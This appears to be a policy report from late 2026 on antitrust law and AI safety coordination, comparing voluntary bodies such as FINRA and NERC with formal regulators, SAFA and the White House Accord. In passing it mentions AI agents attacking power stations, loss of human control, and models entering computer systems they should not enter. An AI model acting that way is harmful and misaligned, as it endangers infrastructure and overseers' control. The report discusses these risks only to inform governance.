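The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government sponsor agreements between competitors when it finds a threat to national defence. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do. Government officials supervise the meetings and keep a full transcript. Companies that stay within the agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases. An agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

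The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment and medicines during the Covid-19 pandemic. The law's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to stop AI agents from attacking power stations might qualify. An agreement to slow research would be a more unusual use of the law, which has mainly been used to secure supplies. The companies also could not start such an agreement without the president's support.

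#### The proposed exemption

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect much more. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Its House companion also has sponsors from both parties. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, lists Google as a supporter. Schiff and Banks presented the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers.

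The text covers several dangers, including theft by hostile countries, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control and self-improvement that could lead to any of these. For such dangers, it would allow companies to do two things:

- share information and assistance in good faith;
- agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI, if they first give the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the restriction.

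A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose it had was insubstantial. That could be difficult for a developer that is ahead. A joint pause might protect its lead and save it money on computing, and a plaintiff would argue that these were substantial purposes.

Under the exemption, companies would have to notify the department but would not need its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a pause. The notice would stay secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn what the companies had agreed to. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the overall danger, for example by letting a less careful developer outside the agreement take the lead.

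The ban on boycotts also has a gap. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office lists boycotts among the practices that stay illegal, but the bill's explicit ban covers only the part about sharing information, not the part about delays. Cloud companies might therefore claim that a joint refusal to carry a rival's model was an agreement to limit its deployment.

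The bill had not become law by early December. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Congress had not released the final text of that bill by 4 December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, and it was unclear whether the exemption would be in it. If Congress leaves out the exemption and does not pass the separate bill before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both houses.

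### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", the Los Angeles Times reports. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the same about its talks with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

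They may have been talking about different things. Under existing law, rivals can fairly safely work on common standards, but not on a joint slowdown. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That request goes much further than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations.

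According to Mondaq, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC aimed his "moat-digging" charge at regulation combined with an exemption from competition law. The regulation could keep new companies out while the exemption let existing ones stop competing. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a broad exemption, but it counts less against one that covers only warnings about dangerous flaws, because such an exemption would do little to keep new companies out.

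Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work, and his department was also considering new guidance. He said that anyone at a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". A meeting alone gives a company no legal protection, but it could lead to a review letter.

Two antitrust enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Both positions are compatible with threat sharing and joint tests, but they do not help developers who believe safety requires a joint slowdown. Kanter also denied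 that companies need to coordinate to make safe products.

Supporters of an exemption reply that companies hold back when the law is uncertain. Just Security, an online law journal, gives the example of American developers, who have not coordinated a response to Chinese companies' distillation of their models. Fear of antitrust law may be part of the reason. But six of these developers already exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, so the law does not stop all such cooperation. Companies may also stay silent to avoid helping a competitor.

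In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about joint slowdowns by AI developers. Of the seven experts quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), two rejected any special treatment, four preferred guidance to an exemption, and one was open to either. One expert wanted regulation instead, arguing that developers had shown they would not make AI safe by themselves. Another said that industries had often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

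A third expert said that agencies would be making a trade-off the Supreme Court may have forbidden in *Professional Engineers* if they accepted that a slowdown harms competition but allowed it because it makes people safer. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, since agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. But guidance cannot authorise something that courts consider illegal, so it would help most with the low-risk acts, for which companies need it least. The September lawsuit also shows that private plaintiffs will sue without waiting for the agencies.

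Neither agency appears to have issued antitrust guidance or a review letter on AI safety cooperation by early December. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but it is about how prosecutors judge a company's internal controls, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

### The European Union's rules

EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it applies to American companies if the agreement affects the European market. The EU's main treaty mentions agreements to limit "technical development", so an agreement to limit training would be an obvious target. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports, in connection with pricing software, that looser coordination or an exchange of information can break the law even without a formal agreement.

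Unlike the Sherman Act, the EU treaty has a written exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only necessary restrictions and leave enough competition. Companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, although they can ask the European Commission for informal guidance on new questions. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is more likely to be lawful if anyone can help write it, the process is open, compliance is voluntary and access is on fair terms.

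EU judges have also been more willing to consider aims other than competition. In 2002, they let the Dutch bar association ban partnerships between lawyers and accountants to protect lawyers' independence. But in 2023 they ruled that such aims cannot justify agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit their use of technology. The three had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement. AI developers could have a stronger case under the written exception because they would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a safeguard, but they would still have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work.

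### Redrafting a limit on training

Suppose developers A, B and C want to agree that "no member trains above level X before June". The sentence limits what each company may develop, sets a common date and applies whether or not a company has made its models safe. A court might condemn it outright. A lawyer could suggest this instead:

- The three pay an independent standards organisation to develop a containment test, and independent experts and customers vote on it alongside developers.
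- The organisation recommends that developers pass the test before they train above level X. It sets no date, and nobody promises to follow the recommendation.
- Each developer decides alone whether to follow it, and publishes its decision.
- Developers send their test results and training plans to an outside assessor, who tells the others about dangerous flaws but not about schedules.
- The organisation notifies the government under the 1984 research law and asks for a business review letter before it starts.

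This version resembles ordinary standards work, and each company remains free to train. But if the members' executives privately assured one another that they would all wait until June, a court could treat the recommendation as a cover for the original agreement.

The new version provides much less certainty. Suppose A would be ready to train above level X in January, B in February and C in April, and each needs two months to pass the test.

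| Arrangement | First training run above level X | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | January | None |
| Original agreement | June | 5 months |
| New version, all three follow it | March | 2 months |
| New version, A ignores it | January | None |

Under the original agreement, A can wait because it knows that B and C are waiting too. Under the new version, A has to decide without their promise to wait, and it has the most to lose by waiting because it is ahead. If A ignores the recommendation, B and C have less reason to follow it.

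The new version is safer in one way, because a developer that follows the recommendation has to pass the test before starting, whereas the original agreement would let all three developers start on 1 June without having fixed anything. A joint agreement with both the test and the date would be safer than either version, but it would bring back most of the legal risk.

The developers could also keep their original wording and lobby a government to make it a legal requirement. American antitrust law generally allows such lobbying, even if the result would reduce competition. Even the subscribers suing the developers don't object to it, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

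## How a voluntary body differs from a formal institution

If a government made the developers' agreement a legal requirement, the developers would face little risk under competition law, but they could no longer get out of the agreement by resigning from the body. The table compares a typical voluntary body with a typical formal institution.

| | Voluntary body | Formal institution |
|---|---|---|
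| Source of authority | Its members' agreement | A law |
| Who must belong | Nobody | Every firm the law covers |
| Funding | Dues that a member can stop paying | Compulsory fees or taxes |
| Power to inspect | Whatever each member allows | Firms must produce records and answer questions |
| Power to fine | Only what members have accepted by contract | Fines that firms owe by law |
| Appeal | Whatever the body's own rules provide | A government agency or a court |
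| Public accountability | Answers to its members | Answers to lawmakers, courts or a supervising agency |
| Speed of change | Weeks or months, if members agree | Months or years |
| Exit | Resign | Leave the business or the country |

The last row limits most of the others. A developer that would lose $50 million in business by resigning will pay a $40 million fine but will resign rather than pay $60 million. If the developer earned $5 billion a year in the United States, and a law there required membership to sell AI, it would pay either fine. So if something outside a voluntary body makes resigning expensive, the body can become more like a formal institution without gaining any new power.

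American brokers and electricity companies both began with voluntary bodies that gained legal authority decades later.

### How brokers lost the right to stay out

In 1938, Congress allowed brokers who traded shares outside the stock exchanges to form their own association under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. No broker had to join, but members could refuse to give outsiders the wholesale discounts they gave one another. A broker who stayed out had to buy new shares at the public's price and could hardly profit from reselling them. Congress had authorised this arrangement, which might otherwise have looked like a boycott.

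The voluntary part disappeared in stages:

- In 1965, the SEC began to set comparable standards for brokers outside NASD, so staying out no longer meant avoiding them.
- In 1975, a new law required the SEC's approval before most of NASD's rules could take effect, and let the SEC change them.
- In 1983, Congress ended the separate scheme for outsiders and made nearly every broker that dealt with the public join.

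Membership in the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was voluntary for 44 years before Congress made it compulsory. In 2007, NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA needs the SEC's approval to adopt most rules. It sends a proposal to the SEC, which publishes it, collects comments and has up to 240 days to approve or reject it. Some changes, such as fee changes, can take effect immediately, although the SEC can suspend them.

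FINRA's member firms elect seven of the industry governors on its board. Small firms elect three, mid-sized firms elect one and large firms elect three, so the largest firms cannot take every industry seat.

FINRA members pay fees based on their revenue, number of registered staff and trades. They also have to hand over records and answer questions. Someone who refuses can lose the right to work for any member firm, which rules out most of the industry. FINRA's largest penalty came in 2021, when the trading app Robinhood paid a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers over service failures and misleading information. FINRA keeps fines separate from its ordinary budget, so it has less reason to fine firms to pay its staff.

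The brokers' association, NASD, had legal authority but was not always strict. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at the customers' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had known about the problem for years without investigating it properly. NASD's inaction had protected its members, but the SEC, as its government supervisor, was able to make it spend $100 million on better enforcement and take at least half its board from outside the industry.

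### The Alpine ruling

A recent case limits what a private body can do before the government reviews its decision. In 2022, a FINRA panel decided to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, for misusing customers' money, and ordered it to stop certain practices in the meantime. A year later, FINRA accused Alpine of ignoring the order and started a faster procedure, under which an expulsion takes effect before the SEC reviews it.

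After Alpine sued, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one in November 2024 that FINRA could not expel the firm in this way until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The majority thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that the Constitution does not let a private organisation put a firm out of business without prior government review. The court allowed FINRA's hearing to continue and emphasised that its ruling was narrow. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

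The court did not decide whether FINRA's other penalties need the same review. But the ruling suggests that if Congress let a private AI body keep a model off the market, a government agency would have to be able to review the ban before it took effect. A developer could keep selling a dangerous model during that review. Congress could deal with this by giving the agency the power to suspend a model immediately.

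### The blackout that ended voluntary electricity standards

In 1965, a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Electricity companies responded in 1968 by founding the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote standards for running the grid, such as how much spare capacity to keep, and relied on peer pressure to make companies follow them.

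The arrangement came under strain in the 1990s, when governments opened electricity markets to competition and companies that had cooperated became rivals. In 1997, a panel NERC commissioned recommended compulsory standards. NERC supported a law to require them, but Congress did not enact one.

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio touched trees that the company had failed to trim. Its alarm software had also failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failures spread until about 50 million people had lost power. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken NERC's voluntary standards, but NERC had no power to fine them. Their first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory and penalise companies that broke them.

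Congress did so in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, certified NERC as the national standard-setter in 2006, and the first binding standards took effect in June 2007. They apply to every company that owns or runs part of the main grid, whether or not it belongs to NERC. The law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout.

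FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot write the standard itself, so the technical work remains with NERC and the industry. A fine cannot take effect until at least 31 days after NERC has notified FERC, which gives the government time to step in. FINRA's fast expulsions had no such delay.

Penalties help only where a binding standard exists. After a freeze shut down power stations in Texas in 2011, investigators recommended better preparation for winter, but NERC issued guidance instead of a binding standard. Ten years later, another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and more than 200 people died. A binding standard for winter preparation did not take effect until April 2023.

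### From Hassabis's proposal to a private authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) was first planned as a body closer to FINRA. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published a proposal on 14 July 2026 for the government to oversee it. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security tests, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. Benchmarks would determine which models counted as frontier, and start-ups and universities would be exempt.

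TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* adds that independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The tests would be voluntary until they proved reliable. After that, any model, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. Hassabis proposed the same move from voluntary to mandatory rules that brokers and electricity companies had gone through, but expected the mandatory stage to "quickly follow" instead of taking decades.

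Demis Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the U.S.-led global watchdog he proposed running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He thought developers would join willingly because being tested would show that they mattered. That might persuade an ambitious newcomer, but Google and OpenAI have little need for the prestige.

Developers also had reason to want a settled procedure because the government had begun to intervene in releases without one. Anthropic and OpenAI had both delayed the wide release of models under pressure from the Trump administration. Hassabis said this ad hoc approach was not sustainable in the long term (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He also said the new body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious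 enough.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Demis Hassabis's proposal within a day, though Elon Musk called it only a good starting point for discussion. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) also lists the heads of Block and Box among its supporters. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that he, Hassabis and Sam Altman all wanted outside testing and a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed mainly about who should hold that power.

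The government seemed interested at first. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials drafted an executive order. Li Jia attributes its failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, while Stan reports that it did not win enough support inside the administration. Both may be true, since the public opposition could have swayed officials.

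Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then continued without the government, and OpenAI confirmed in September that they were building on Hassabis's idea. Nearly everything else comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, an article of 24 September that relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan, and from reports that repeated it. According to these accounts, SAFA would:

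- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- decide which independent auditors are qualified.

The third task could be especially useful, because developers' promises are often too vague for anyone to check.

The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, and Li Jia reports that some planners wanted to add tests to CAISI's. Two testers could catch more dangers if they used different methods, but developers would have to prepare for both. A private body would also struggle to replace CAISI in weapons-related testing, because testers need secret information that governments hold.

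Candidates for the leadership had close ties to the companies and organisations that SAFA would deal with. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. Li Jia names Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers. Barnes runs METR, an evaluator that SAFA might have to certify, and Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Few people without such ties understand frontier AI well, but FINRA's rules on public board members exist to limit the influence of people who have them.

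The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. None of the three appears to have announced a launch by early December.

### What FINRA has that SAFA lacks

| | FINRA | SAFA as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary, with terms still undecided |
| Government role | The SEC supervises it and approves most rules | None |
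| Access to records | Members must provide them | Not set out |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeal outside the body | To the SEC, then a federal court | None reported |
| Board | More public members than industry members | Not settled |
| Funding | Compulsory fees | Not settled |

American courts also generally bar firms from suing FINRA for damages over its work as a regulator. A private club would lack this protection, so if SAFA refused to certify an auditor or criticised a model, the company it harmed could sue.

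SAFA could copy some of these features without a law. Its founders could give outsiders most of the board seats, publish draft standards for comment and let an independent panel hear appeals. They could also sign contracts giving SAFA the right to see their records. But SAFA would still have no power over Meta, xAI or any other developer that had not signed, and a founder could leave when its contract ended.

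### The White House Accord

The government soon produced an agreement of its own, but it was much weaker than what the draft order might have led to. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Duball took it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

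Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the Accord, while xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but do not belong to the Forum. Government involvement therefore brought in xAI, which the other developers' own body had not managed to do.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company agreed to have:

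- internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and stop them from getting into computer systems they should not enter;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of its board that reviews the company's compliance.

The Accord has no penalties, and it had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials from the government's Super Intelligence Force met representatives of the six companies. According to CNA, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for the board committee to meet by then.

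The auditors may therefore start a month before there are standards for them to check. The companies also have not fully defined the "critical areas" that their controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting. If each company defines the areas and writes the standards for itself, a clean audit could mean something different at each of the six companies. SAFA's planned work on standards and auditors could fill this gap, but it might not be ready in time.

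Reports disagree about whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* says they are, but the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the Accord itself nonbinding. LaCasse also says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, so in practice the deadlines are targets. They are still an improvement, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor.

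Officials have influence that the Accord does not mention, because companies may fear the government. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend a model in June, so a company may not want to disappoint the same administration six months later. The force's chairman, Jay Clayton, also knows how a supervised self-regulator works, because he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. But fear of an unpredictable government depends on who is in office, and it gives companies no clear standard to meet or procedure for appealing.

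### Principles in Britain and binding duties elsewhere

The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched the day after the Washington meeting, ask for even less. They came out of confidential discussions that followed a September meeting at the king's house in Scotland, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the ten principles include the view that prudence at the frontier is common sense and that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design".

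It is unclear what the companies did to adopt the principles. LaCasse writes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed them, while Khaleej Times says only that several of these companies helped to develop them. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) describes the principles as values and limits that people can use to judge their choices. A critic could accuse a company of ignoring them, but it would be hard to audit whether a model was "honest by design" without a more exact definition.

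Australia plans to make safety duties compulsory. Under the proposal it announced on 10 November, a new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical advice. According to Piper Alderman, developers would have to identify and manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new rules as the technology changes, in addition to meeting duties on security, evaluation and incident reports. A developer that left an industry body would still have these duties unless it also withdrew from Australia.

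The proposal leaves open many of the questions that a voluntary body also faces. The government has not said which companies count as frontier developers, what counts as a serious risk, how quickly companies must report an incident or whether directors could be personally liable. It has also not decided how far it could use a company's own incident reports against it. A parliamentary committee recommended limits on this use to encourage companies to report problems early. Without such limits, compulsory reporting could make developers less willing to share warnings voluntarily.

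Illinois also has a binding law on audits of AI developers. A company that fails to hire an auditor under the White House Accord has only broken a promise, whereas ignoring a legal duty to have an audit is against the law, even if the company withdraws its promise first.

### Speed and expertise against force

Supporters of voluntary bodies usually argue that they can start work sooner and hire better people. Kellerman, in *AI*, quotes the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who thinks self-regulation has the best chance of producing a well-funded and technically capable safety team without waiting several years. The argument about hiring seems right, since the companies can pay more than a government agency usually does. The argument about speed is less clear. Hassabis wanted his body running within months, and SAFA's planners were still discussing who should lead it and what it should do in late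 September.

Voluntary standards are easier to revise. Hassabis wanted new tests perhaps every quarter, but a body that needed government approval for each revision could wait almost eight months for it, as FINRA may have to. By then developers would have released newer models. A law could avoid this delay by requiring developers to pass the current test and letting the technical body update it immediately, with an agency able to suspend a bad change. FINRA already makes some changes this way. Slow revision is therefore only a weak argument against a legal duty, though it does mean the duty should be designed carefully.

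Critics mainly object that a voluntary body cannot make an unwilling developer do anything. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports. In December, he asked Congress for a separate AI regulator. Evidence from other industries mostly supports him. The chemical industry's programme achieved little on pollution while it had no penalties, and the nuclear operators' institute could rely on a regulator with the power to close plants. FirstEnergy failed to trim its trees even though NERC's voluntary standards already existed.

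Voluntary bodies may also delay laws by making a problem look solved. According to Li Jia's summary, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to respond to public concern about risks. The White House Accord fits that description fairly well, because it came as demands for regulation were growing and Trump presented it as "self-policing".

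It is harder to show that the Accord or SAFA has delayed a law. Congress had passed no major AI safety law before either existed. Two of SAFA's planned founders, Anthropic and OpenAI, also published new proposals for AI regulation shortly before the December meeting, according to LaCasse. Companies that wanted a private body only to prevent regulation would probably have said less about regulation, though Anthropic and OpenAI may hope to shape the rules.

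NERC's history partly supports both sides. The industry operated under voluntary standards for 37 years, until a huge blackout persuaded Congress to make them enforceable. But when the law passed, NERC had standards and experienced staff ready. It submitted 107 standards to FERC, which approved 83 in March 2007 and held back the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. If SAFA wants its standards to be useful to a future regulator, it will have to write them precisely enough to be enforced.
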